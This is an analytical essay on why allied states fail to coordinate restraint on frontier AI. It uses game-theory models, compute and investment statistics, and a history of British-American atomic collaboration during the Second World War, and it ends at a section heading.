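# Why allied states fail to coordinate restraint on frontier technology

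## What coordinated restraint means among allies

Coordinated restraint is an arrangement in which several states each limit the development, use or sale of a technology, on the understanding that the others do the same. The best-known examples are the arms-control treaties between Cold War adversaries. Allies should find such agreements easier to reach.

Allied states are states that do not expect to fight one another and are tied by defence treaties or by membership of the European Union or the G7 group of large democracies. They include the United States, the EU's members, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. They share intelligence, so each can learn a good deal about what the others are building. They trade freely, and their regulators already talk to one another. None has to fear that a partner who cheats on an agreement will use the advantage to invade.

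Yet allies often fail to agree on limits, or agree and then stay out. Staying out of such an arrangement, weakening it, or breaking it while others keep to it is called defection. The term comes from game theory and carries no blame, since a government may defect because it sincerely thinks the danger is small. The 2026 edition of the *AI Index Report*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that governments acted on artificial intelligence in 2025 "but not in the same direction". Among the allies, the first prohibitions in the EU's AI Act took effect while the United States turned towards deregulation, and Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed their own law.

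Some of the difficulty comes from the openness between allies, which was supposed to help. The easier it is for people and investment to move between two countries, the more either one risks by restraining itself alone. San Francisco can lure away a London start-up's staff and investors with a job offer and a term sheet, whereas a Chinese city would struggle to do so.

### Forms of restraint

A ban forbids an activity outright, as many countries do with human cloning. A licence allows the activity only for those a regulator has approved. A duty to test before release lets a developer build an AI model but requires it to look for dangerous abilities before the public gets access. A pause stops specified work for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Most limits on exports are export controls, which are laws that require a government licence before goods, software or knowledge can be sent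 to foreigners.

For AI, some proposals would require a licence for computing power, because an inspector can visit a building full of chips. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, compares this with the accreditation that laboratories need before they handle hazardous substances. The essay also notes that no major jurisdiction had banned work on general AI. The EU prohibitions now in force cover particular uses of AI and do not stop anyone from training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The essay suggests that governments either did not see the threat as immediate or worried that a ban would merely push the research elsewhere. Either reason would lead to the same inaction, so the inaction does not show which one applied, and this is the main difficulty in interpreting any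 of these cases.

It also matters whose capability a rule limits. A state that restrains its own laboratories gives up a capability it could have had and depends on others to hold back as well, whereas refusing to sell to a rival costs it revenue and leaves the rival without the capability. An official who mainly wants to stay ahead will therefore tend to resist limits on domestic laboratories and favour limits on sales to rivals, without being inconsistent.

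Restraint in selling has its own coordination problem, because an ally that keeps selling gains the customers others turn away. That is why the Biden administration pressed the Netherlands and Japan hard to control exports of the machines that make advanced chips, as Scott recounts in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance* (2025). The leading state can also relax its own limits. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and in January the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule allowing such sales under case-by-case licensing. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a Washington think-tank study, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

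### AI as a strategic asset

Governments see AI as more than an ordinary consumer product, partly because of the money invested in it, and this makes restraint harder. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts the 2026 spending of America's biggest technology companies on computing clusters at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of American GDP. Few finance ministers would willingly keep their country out of an investment boom of that size.

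Restraint can also cover military use. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the large technology firms, traces how quickly those firms dropped their reluctance to do defence work. OpenAI amended its usage policy in January 2024 to allow military customers. Meta opened its Llama models to American national-security agencies that November, and Google removed its long-standing bar on using its AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. By then the Trump administration had made it formal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", citing both economic competitiveness and national security as the purpose.

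Such language makes allies somewhat uneasy because they depend on American suppliers. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that capped exports of AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration later rescinded it, but other governments had by then seen that Washington could and would ration computing power. They have responded by pursuing sovereign AI, meaning models, chips and data centres that a state can keep using without another state's permission. Scott reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible European Commissioner, told the European Parliament that the priority was "to build up European capacities when it comes to AI". The Commission announced a €20 billion scheme for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips, and President Macron gathered about €110 billion of investment pledges for France at a summit in February 2025.

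There are two reasons to be cautious about the talk of sovereignty. According to the AI Now Institute, Nvidia coined the term. It also sells the chips that sovereign projects need, so a state can spend heavily on independence and still rely on an American chip designer. Progress has also been slow. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in the gigafactories in June 2025, but a year later Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that no construction had begun.

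The strategic framing is also useful to industry. AI Now argues that firms have invoked a race with China since the mid-2010s to fend off regulation, including a federal data-protection law and a package of antitrust reforms. The security concern may still be valid, but ministers who raise it may be repeating an argument they heard from lobbyists.

### Who has what

The allies hold very unequal shares of the world's AI computing power. As of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, places 72 percent of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. Ownership is similarly concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding an estimated 71 percent of the world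 total at the end of 2025.

The figures for individual allies are older. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note by US Federal Reserve economist Haag (2025), puts the EU's share of high-end AI computing at 4.8 percent. The cloud column below comes from that note, and the supercomputer column comes from its accompanying data, the Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies, Accessible Data* (2025). The model counts and investment totals come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

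| | Notable AI models, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2025 ($ billion) | AI supercomputer capacity, July 2025 (US = 100) | Cloud capacity (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 285.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Britain | 1 | 5.9 | 0.7 | 17.7 |
| France | 1 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Canada | 1 | 4.3 | no figure | 9.5 |
| Germany | not listed | 3.9 | 2.3 | 16.0 |
| South Korea | 5 | 1.8 | no figure | no figure |
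| Japan | not listed | 1.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

These numbers are rough. The supercomputer data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Epoch AI picks the "notable" models by hand and counts a model for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there. The investment totals leave out government money. But no plausible correction would close gaps this large, and the investment gap is growing. Private AI investment rose 160 percent in the United States in 2025 and 7 percent in Europe. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round that March was nearly twice what investors put into all of Europe's AI companies that year.

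The gap in investment is also wider than the gap in the number of new companies. Stanford HAI reports that the United States had 1,953 newly funded AI companies in 2025 and Britain had 172, a ratio of about eleven to one, while the ratio of investment was more than forty-eight to one. Britain can start AI companies but lacks the very large funding rounds that pay for specialised hardware. This would also explain why it has nearly 18 percent of America's cloud capacity but less than 1 percent of its observed AI supercomputing.

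Known plans would do little to narrow the EU's capacity gap with the United States. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026), European capacity was about 6 percent of American capacity in mid-2025. If all announced capacity is built, that ratio will fall below 2 percent at the end of 2027 and return to roughly 6 percent by 2030.

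South Korea shows why a single ranking of allies misleads. It had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation when Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote, and its private investment was small. But it produced five notable models, more than all of Europe, and it is home to SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three leading makers of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI systems. The Netherlands and Japan hold a similar position in chip-making machines. An ally may have almost no frontier development of its own to restrain and still be indispensable to a limit on exports.

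The numbers are discouraging for restraint on development. If France had forbidden its laboratories to train frontier models in 2025, it would have removed one of the 95 entries on a worldwide list, and that was France's only entry. The United States could change the world's course by acting alone, but it would also give up the most. Just Security's essay argues that the actors with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and the reverse, and calls this the tragedy of the subject. The essay is as much about companies as countries, but its description fits the allies well enough.

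### Three fears

When governments explain why they will not bind themselves, they mostly describe what they would lose. They usually call it "competitiveness," a word that covers three different fears.

One risk of restraint is that investment goes elsewhere. A company facing an extra year of approvals for a data centre in Germany can build it in Texas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and found that a one-year delay cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, which is more than the cost of doubling its electricity price. The delays they studied came from construction and power supply, not AI law, so the estimate shows that investors are sensitive to time but not that a safety rule has ever driven one away. Firms know that governments worry about losing investment. OpenAI reportedly threatened to relocate if Washington did not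 support it sufficiently. The threat is odd, since the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and it may show how easy such threats are to make.

Governments also fear that skilled people will leave. A researcher in Toronto whose laboratory has to abandon a line of work can resume it in California. This fear stems partly from the fear of losing companies, because people follow employers. According to Just Security, about a fifth of new AI PhDs went into industry two decades ago, and around 70 percent did by the time of its essay. A country that loses companies can therefore expect to lose graduates too, along with their unwritten knowledge.

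The fear of losing a technological lead differs from the fear of losing investment because a country can fall behind even if no staff or money leaves. If Britain holds a model back for six months of tests while an American competitor releases its own, the British developer arrives second in a market it might have led. The competitor may also be outside the alliance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has cited the prospect of authoritarian governments dominating military AI as a reason to speed up American progress. An agreement among allies would not address that worry, even if they all kept it, because China would not be a party to it. A common rule does much more to reduce the fear of losing investment, at least where every place an investor would consider has adopted it.

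### Questions for each case

Allies have faced this choice in seven cases: atomic weapons after 1942, embryonic stem cells, chip-making machines, the EU's AI Act, Britain's AI bill, the June 2026 American ban on foreign access to two AI models, and the AI summits and treaties since 2023. The cases differ in almost every way, so it helps to ask the same questions about each.

Each case of proposed restraint raises four questions. The first is what restraint someone proposed, and on whom. A vague declaration and a licensing law are both "limits", but a government risks little by signing a vague declaration. The second is who would have borne the burden. It may fall on one company, a scientific field or a whole country's standing, and those who would bear it usually know this before anyone else does. The third is which of three fears officials voiced (losing investment, people or a lead), and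 whether they voiced it at the time or only afterwards, when they needed a justification. The fourth is what then happened to the proposal and to what officials had feared losing.

The outcome could also have other explanations. A minister who warns of lost investment may privately doubt that the technology is dangerous, may have taken the argument from a firm with money at stake, or may be avoiding a quarrel with a stronger ally. The public statement could be identical in each case, so the evidence has to come from private papers where archives have opened, the timing of changes in position, and what governments did once they no longer feared losing investment.

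## The incentives to defect, and what can change them

Suppose five allies of equal size are considering a limit on frontier AI. Each ally that adopts the limit loses 3 units, which can stand for revenue, research speed or anything else its government values. Its restraint also reduces a danger that all five share, and that reduction is worth 1 unit to every ally, including the one that restrained. If all five adopt the limit, each gains 5 and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. If none do, each nets 0, so all five governments prefer the agreement to no agreement.

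Each ally would do better still if the other four restrained without it. It would receive 4 and give up nothing, while the four that keep to the limit would net 1 each. An ally gives up 3 by restraining and gets back only 1 from its own restraint, so it loses 2 however many of the others restrain. If all five governments reason this way, they each end up with 0.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) lists five conditions that mark coordination failures: several independent actors, a two-way choice that can harm the others, a private advantage in defecting, a better result for everyone if all cooperate, and some obstacle to enforcement. The five allies have both the private advantage and the better common result, which are enough by themselves to make universal defection the only stable outcome of a single round.

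If investment can move between countries and one ally stays outside the agreement, each of the four allies that restrain loses a further 1 to the outsider, because some companies build their data centres and hire their staff where the limit does not apply.

| | Each restraining ally | The ally that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| All five restrain | 2 | none |
| One stays out, investment stays put | 1 | 4 |
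| One stays out, investment moves | 0 | 8 |
| Nobody restrains | none | 0 |

The gain from defecting triples from 2 to 6. The four who keep their word are no better off than if they had never started.

Allies deal with one another year after year, which can help them sustain a limit. Suppose the others will abandon the limit for good as soon as anyone defects. A defector then gets 4 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 2 every year. A government will therefore keep to the agreement if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If investment is mobile, the one-off gain rises to 8, and the government has to value next year's payoff at least three-quarters as much as this year's. A minister facing an election in eighteen months may not value it that highly. The threat is even weaker if the investment never moves back, because the defector then keeps part of its gain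 after the agreement collapses.

### Regulatory competition

Each state that exercises restraint loses the extra unit because of regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules to attract or keep mobile firms, capital and workers. Companies respond with regulatory arbitrage, arranging their business so that the most convenient country's rules apply.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or extends its enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company that finds the resulting rules too burdensome can leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China when they faced its censorship laws. At each step, a government must weigh the harm it wants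 to prevent against what it might lose, knowing that other governments are trying to attract the same firms.

The article *AI regulation* (2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If countries keep different rules and open markets, firms exploit the differences. If each country instead requires its own version of every product, firms lose economies of scale and may not bother with smaller markets. A common rule would avoid both problems, so the article predicts some pressure for harmonisation among countries with similar interests. It also predicts that these efforts will struggle, because the stakes are high and interests differ.

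Lancieri and colleagues see four possible global outcomes. Countries may live with a patchwork of local rules, harmonise them, follow the standard of one strict and powerful market, or split into separate national systems. They think a mixture is most likely, with states insisting on independence in areas such as computing power and training data but cooperating where the economic benefits are clear. Their example of a strict market setting the standard is Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after an EU mandate. They doubt that AI will follow this pattern, and point out that Meta and Apple have delayed AI products in Europe.

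Those delays are evidence of a narrower problem than ministers usually describe, because a company that withholds a product from Europe has not moved a laboratory out of Europe. Relocating does not exempt a company from a rule on sales, which applies to anyone who sells in that market, but a company can escape a limit on training by training the model elsewhere. The five-ally example with mobile investment therefore fits limits on development much better than rules on sales.

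### Relative gains

So far each ally has considered only its own gains, but governments may also care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with another state. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this idea against liberal theorists who argued that international institutions could help self-interested states cooperate. He argued that a state may reject a deal that would benefit it greatly because its partners would benefit more.

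Grieco called states "defensive positionalists". Some governments may want to be first, but all of them fear that a gap will strengthen somebody else. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, reproduces the formula behind the claim. If a state receives *a* and its partner receives *b*, the state values the result at

*a* − *k*(*b* − *a*)

where *k* measures how much it minds the gap. Take an ally inside the agreement when one other has stayed out and investment has not moved. It nets 1 and the outsider gets 4. If *k* is 0.5, it values that outcome at 1 − 0.5 × 3, which is minus 0.5. It would rather have no agreement at all, although the agreement leaves it better off.

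Lieshout found two faults in Grieco's account. First, the formula lets a state accept bargains that Grieco's text says it should refuse. If a state is offered 25 while its partner gets 60, the text says it should refuse, but with *k* at 0.7 the formula gives a positive value, 0.5, so the state accepts. Second, Grieco left out what happens if the state refuses. A country facing conquest will join an alliance that benefits its partner far more, because the alternative is worse. For AI, this means that an ally should be more willing to accept an unequal bargain the more it fears having no limits at all.

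Grieco held that *k* never falls to zero, even among allies. One reason, which he quoted from the theorist Kenneth Waltz, is that no state can be sure of another's future intentions. His notes give economic evidence from plans for a European monetary union, which broke down between 1972 and 1976. The studies he cites attribute the breakdown to a belief in Britain, France, Ireland and Italy that West Germany was gaining more than they were, although none of the four expected a German invasion.

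America's dealings with Japan are a case closer to technology. In 1989 the US Defense Department wrote that the greatest challenge to the country's technological and industrial base would come from its own allies. *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* (2024) traces that fear through the history of one project, the FSX fighter aircraft. Washington had spent decades helping Japan build aircraft. When the two countries agreed to develop the FSX together, Commerce Department officials worried that Japan would use what it learned to build airliners and compete with Boeing. The final agreement contained elaborate export controls, which had until then been America's strongest economic weapon against the Soviet bloc. Japan's output of engines and airframes had been only about 5 percent of America's in 1978, so American officials were worrying about where Japan might be in twenty years.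 Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) had compared the FSX with disputes over satellites and high-definition television, and found that the concern did not matter equally in all three.

National position and company interest are hard to separate in such episodes. In 1983 the Japanese firm Nippon Steel tried to buy an American maker of alloys for jet engines. According to *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends*, the US Air Force objected that America would come to depend on a foreign supplier, and American engine manufacturers objected because they feared Japanese competition. The seller withdrew, though either objection alone might have been enough to stop the sale.

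Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern about relative gains can block agreement between two states but matters much less when there are more. In the example of the five allies, a restraining ally is 3 behind the outsider and level with the three other restrainers, so its average gap is only 0.75. With *k* at 0.5, it now values the result at about 0.6 and stays in. Relative gains should therefore be less of an obstacle for a group of roughly equal states than for a pair. But Snidal allowed that they could still shape cooperation when a few states are far more important than the rest, and AI is such a case. If a French official compares France only with the United States, relative gains can block agreement as they do between two states.

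### When a pause is in a state's interest

The five-ally example assumes a fixed level of danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets it vary. The paper models two rival states that each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or pause. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field. A pause is a temporary halt to make the work as safe as possible, and one of the two states still eventually builds the system. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

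The model has four variables:

- The capability gap is the lead of the stronger state, the Frontrunner, over the weaker one, the Laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, counts the harm of a catastrophe in units of a safe win. At 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning safely is good.
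- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, stands for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In the equations one side always wins, however, so in practice it measures how easily the state that is behind can overtake.

Racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning, and the price is the 15 percent risk. A state whose rival is pausing does better to pause as well if

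*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *p* − 1

where *p* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival is racing, the condition becomes

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1) × *p* − 1

which is harder to meet, because a state that pauses alone gives up much of its chance of winning. The two conditions divide the possibilities into what Roussel and colleagues call four strategic worlds. The table works out where they fall for bitter enemies (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1).

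| World | What the states do | Relative strength | Cost of losing control, *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal | Below 1.59 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause | Equal | 1.59 to 8.86 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does | Equal | Above 8.86 |
| Subversion | The Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races | Frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning | 1.35 to 3.56 |

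Only Preemption resembles the dilemma of the five allies. In the Trust world neither state wants to cheat, and doubt about the other keeps them from pausing. Reassurance can solve that problem, but it doesn't change the incentive of an ally that gains 2 by defecting on a partner it fully trusts. In the equations, a pause also becomes easier when the winner's advantage shrinks or uncertainty grows. Between equals, reducing that advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for entering the Trust world from 1.59 to 0.81, and doubling the uncertainty lowers it to 0.76.

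Roussel and colleagues believe governments increasingly think that losing control would be very harmful. They cite open letters from researchers, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This is evidence of concern, but none of those governments paused any AI development. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

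Much of the disagreement about racing is over the values of these variables. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They dispute these payoffs, arguing that racing adds to several separate dangers, including preventive war by a rival that fears losing, and that the winner may not gain the power to dominate anyone. In the Roussel model, this means that *C* is higher and *W* lower than the racers think. They also argue that a state's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race, so each state partly controls what its rival does.

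Allies do fail to agree on restraint, and the causes must lie in something that the model of two rival superpowers leaves out. Applied to allies, that model suggests they should have almost no problem. If one ally builds a powerful system, the others can expect to trade with it and benefit, so the winner's advantage over them is small. If that advantage is 0.1 between equal states, both thresholds fall below zero. Each ally would then pause whatever the other did, even if a catastrophe did no harm beyond the loss of the system's benefits.

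In the model, capital and researchers cannot move between the two states. It has no third state, so it leaves out any worry two allies might share about China. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would leave less room for a pause, and they note that governments also answer to voters and factions at home. The model gives both states the same *C*, so it cannot represent one ally that is frightened and another that is not. One practical lesson for allies is that a leading state can reduce the winner's advantage through a treaty that guarantees its partners a share of the benefits.

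### The race as a self-fulfilling idea

Payoffs in a model are fixed, but ministers act on their beliefs about the payoffs, and those beliefs can be wrong. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that this has happened with AI. Politicians and companies describe AI as a race, so every safeguard looks like a handicap. Each government expects the others not to hold back and removes its own safeguards before they can take advantage of them. This makes the expectation true and exposes all of them to the same dangers.

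Abiri calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions. The first is that a lead will last, but the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows innovation a great deal. Abiri disputes this, partly by citing studies that find environmental regulation has small effects on competitiveness. The third is that moving faster makes a country safer, but Abiri thinks deregulation makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable systems more likely.

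The example of the five allies depends heavily on the second assumption. They face a dilemma only because restraint costs 3 and returns 1 to the ally that adopts it. If the true cost were 0.8, each ally would gain 0.2 by restraining alone, provided investment did not move elsewhere, and would need no treaty. A government that wrongly believed the cost was 3 would then forgo that gain. If the cost really is 3, correcting the rhetoric changes nothing, because each ally does better by defecting even without any talk of a race.

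Abiri's evidence does not settle which is right. Environmental rules may be a poor guide to a licence for training frontier models. Fast catch-up works against restraint as well as for it, since a country that ignores a limit would soon match those that observe it. And a lead of a few months could matter a lot if AI systems are speeding up AI research. The argument is strongest for modest measures such as disclosure and testing, which could plausibly benefit the country that adopts them more than they burden it, and much weaker for a pause.

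### Penalties, clauses and payments

If the dilemma is real, the allies can try to change the payoffs. The direct way is to punish any state that stays out. With mobile investment, a penalty above 6 removes the gain from defecting. A penalty above 2 would be enough if investment did not move.

The economist William Nordhaus worked out the best-known scheme of this kind in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, only coalitions that cut emissions very little held together. A small tariff was enough to sustain a large coalition that made substantial cuts, although higher carbon prices required higher tariffs.

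The main objection to an AI club is that the United States, the country most likely to stay out, is also the hardest to punish. A European tariff on American AI services would immediately raise costs for the European companies that depend on them. Clubs are also hard to start, because a lone founding member gives up 3, gains 1 and has nobody to help it punish the other four.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) adapts the idea to AI by proposing an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies, as meeting agreed standards of oversight. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could also deny those states specialised chips. This ties the penalty to the technology and gives governments a reason to supervise their own firms. But AI now goes into so many products that customs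 officers would struggle to tell which ones the ban covers, and the certifying body would have to be willing to fail a powerful member.

Both schemes need members to know who is complying. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that lasting restraint of almost any kind requires international verification. Inspectors could verify compliance today because most AI chips sit in a fairly small number of large data centres, but this is getting harder. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller sites. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse to take part. Shared intelligence gives allies a head start on verification, though probably none of them would welcome even an ally's inspector in a military data centre.

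A minimum-participation clause works without punishment, by making the obligations bind only once a stated number or set of states has joined. If the number is five, an ally that stays out stops the whole agreement and gets 0, while one that joins gets 2. An ally cannot free-ride, because the others are not bound unless it joins. The clause also protects governments that fear being the only ones to keep their word.

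However, any one ally can now block the other four. Lowering the threshold to four removes this veto but again tempts the fifth ally to stay out and collect 8. The clause also does nothing about a state that joins and then cheats, and it gives no reason to join to a government that would rather have no agreement.

Suppose one of the five doubts the danger and values each ally's restraint at 0.5 instead of 1. Universal restraint would give it 2.5 at a cost of 3, so it refuses rather than lose 0.5. The other four can win its agreement by paying it 0.15 each, or 0.6 in total. All five then gain, the doubter by 0.1 and the others by 1.85 each.

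Allies have long used such side payments. Grieco records that Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to bring them into the European Monetary System, and that Sweden, which wanted Norway in a proposed economic union, offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank, largely to support Norwegian industry. The sums can be small only if the agreement also has a clause saying it takes effect only when all five join. Without that clause, and if investment is mobile, the doubter could let the other four go ahead and get 6 by staying out. The four would then have to pay it more than 6.5 in total to bring it in. Payments also give any ally that hopes for money a reason to exaggerate its doubts.

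Some recent proposals start without the strongest states. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes a coalition of middle powers that could put pressure on the superpowers, partly by restricting trade. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would instead go through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Lancieri and colleagues expect some blocs of aligned countries to harmonise their rules anyway, to recover the economies of scale they lose through fragmentation.

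A coalition without America looks much like the third row of the first table, where four restrainers net nothing and the outsider gets 8. The real position may be worse, because restraint by countries with so few frontier models would reduce the danger only slightly. Countries that supply chip-making machines or memory chips have more to bargain with, but using this would mean restricting sales to America, the ally that protects them.

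### Other reasons to refuse

A government may stay out of an agreement because it doubts the danger, like the ally that valued restraint at 0.5, rather than because it fears losing investment, people or a lead. The best test is to offer a deal that binds every competitor. A government that fears loss should accept, since no competitor could then take its investment, while one that doubts the danger should still refuse. Real sceptics should also show little interest in cheap precautions that put no business at risk, such as funding safety research. The test is imperfect, because people find it easier to doubt a danger when believing in it would mean giving something up, and officials may have talked themselves into sincere doubt.

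Lobbying leaves different evidence. Lancieri and colleagues use the term regulatory capture for rules that mainly reflect business wishes, and say that the French AI company Mistral partly achieved this in the EU. If a company is behind a country's position, the exemptions ministers request should fit that company's products more closely than the whole industry's needs. The change of position should also follow the company's meetings with ministers, and other parts of the government may disagree. A common rule might not satisfy the company either, if it would cut the company's profits everywhere. Lobbying is hard to distinguish from the country's own fear of loss when a company fears only its foreign competitors, because both then support the same position. Only records of who first made the argument can separate them.

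A stronger ally can also use a penalty to discourage restraint. Each of the five nets 2 from a full agreement, so a partner can keep one of them out by threatening it with a loss greater than 2. Abiri describes the Trump administration as pressing allies to adopt its deregulatory approach. If coercion explains a government's refusal, that government should have favoured the limit before the threat and should favour it again once the threat ends. Allies less exposed to the same partner should resist the pressure for longer.

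Governments seldom get an offer that would bind every competitor. The nearest substitute is for a rival to adopt the same limit. That weakens a refusal based on fear of loss, but a sceptic, a captured ministry or a government under threat still has the same reason to refuse.

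## Atomic weapons: Britain, France and West Germany, 1942 to 1969

Most official papers on the first atomic weapons are now open, so historians can compare what governments told their allies with what officials wrote to one another. Britain and France built their own bombs against American wishes, while West Germany built none. Except in a plan for international control that failed at the United Nations, the United States asked all three to hold back while it kept building bombs itself.

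### The quarrel over wartime exchange

Britain was ahead at first, and its scientists had already concluded that a bomb was feasible when President Roosevelt suggested a joint project in October 1941. The British government was in no hurry to accept. A year later, the Americans were starting to build factories that Britain could not afford, and the British government was now asking for a partnership.

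Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime science, and his deputy James Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard, saw little reason to agree. In December 1942 Bush signed a *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, now available from the National Security Archive. He told his superiors they could stop all exchange with Britain, share everything, or share information "only to the extent that it can be used now by the recipient", and he recommended the third option.

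Under Bush's plan, Britain would get the science of plutonium but no plant designs, and nothing on the bomb itself. The British had told him that they would not manufacture bomb material during the war, so American plant designs could not help them fight it. He had also worked out what America would lose if Britain and Canada stopped helping in return. British research on diffusion, a way of separating the explosive form of uranium, was useful but not vital. Canada might withhold heavy water, a material for one type of reactor, but the planned American plants would make several times as much as the Canadian one. He was less sure about uranium ore.

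According to *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), a commentary on one of Conant's memos, Conant and Bush also suspected that Britain wanted the project for its commercial value after the war. Conant left this out of the memo, and Bush left it out of his report, which shares a passage on secrecy with the memo almost word for word. Bush did predict that atomic power could "greatly influence the entire world economic relationship", so he was thinking about post-war industry. Sir Wallace Akers, the head of the British project, probably added to their suspicion because he came from Imperial Chemical Industries, which might have profited from atomic power. Churchill mentioned the problems that had arisen with Akers in a telegram home in August 1943 (Churchill Papers, 1943).

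In February 1943 Churchill complained to Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins that the War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs" (*Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, 1943). The U.S. State Department's *List of papers* records further British requests in late February, March and April. Roosevelt gave way in May, on the condition, according to another telegram in the Churchill Papers, that the weapon should be available for use in the current war. That condition answered the objection Bush had put in writing, and Churchill dealt with the unwritten one by giving up Britain's commercial claims.

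### What Britain signed at Quebec

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. Its main terms were these:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would pass information to a third party without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide what Britain received of any post-war industrial or commercial advantages.
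- A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members would supervise the work. Scientists on the same part of the project would exchange research freely, but exchange about large plants would need the committee's approval.

The stated reason for the fourth term was the "heavy burden of production falling upon the United States". Churchill disclaimed any commercial interest beyond what the president might consider "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". Bush had not asked for this in the talks on exchange. In a later *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, he recalled negotiating a wartime arrangement with Sir John Anderson, the responsible British minister, from a draft in which Churchill himself had included post-war points.

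Britain had in effect made a side payment by conceding an industry that did not yet exist. It benefited while the war lasted, as British scientists joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos within months. But the bargain depended on one president's goodwill. At his Hyde Park home in September 1944, Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it. He died seven months later. According to the U.S. State Department, American officials then had no authenticated text of this promise, and the secretary of war had to ask the British for a photocopy. Congress had approved neither the Hyde Park agreement nor the earlier Quebec one. London did not present the Quebec text to Parliament until 1954, going by the date of the command paper in the UK Parliament's entry for the *Articles of agreement governing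 collaboration* (1943).

### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

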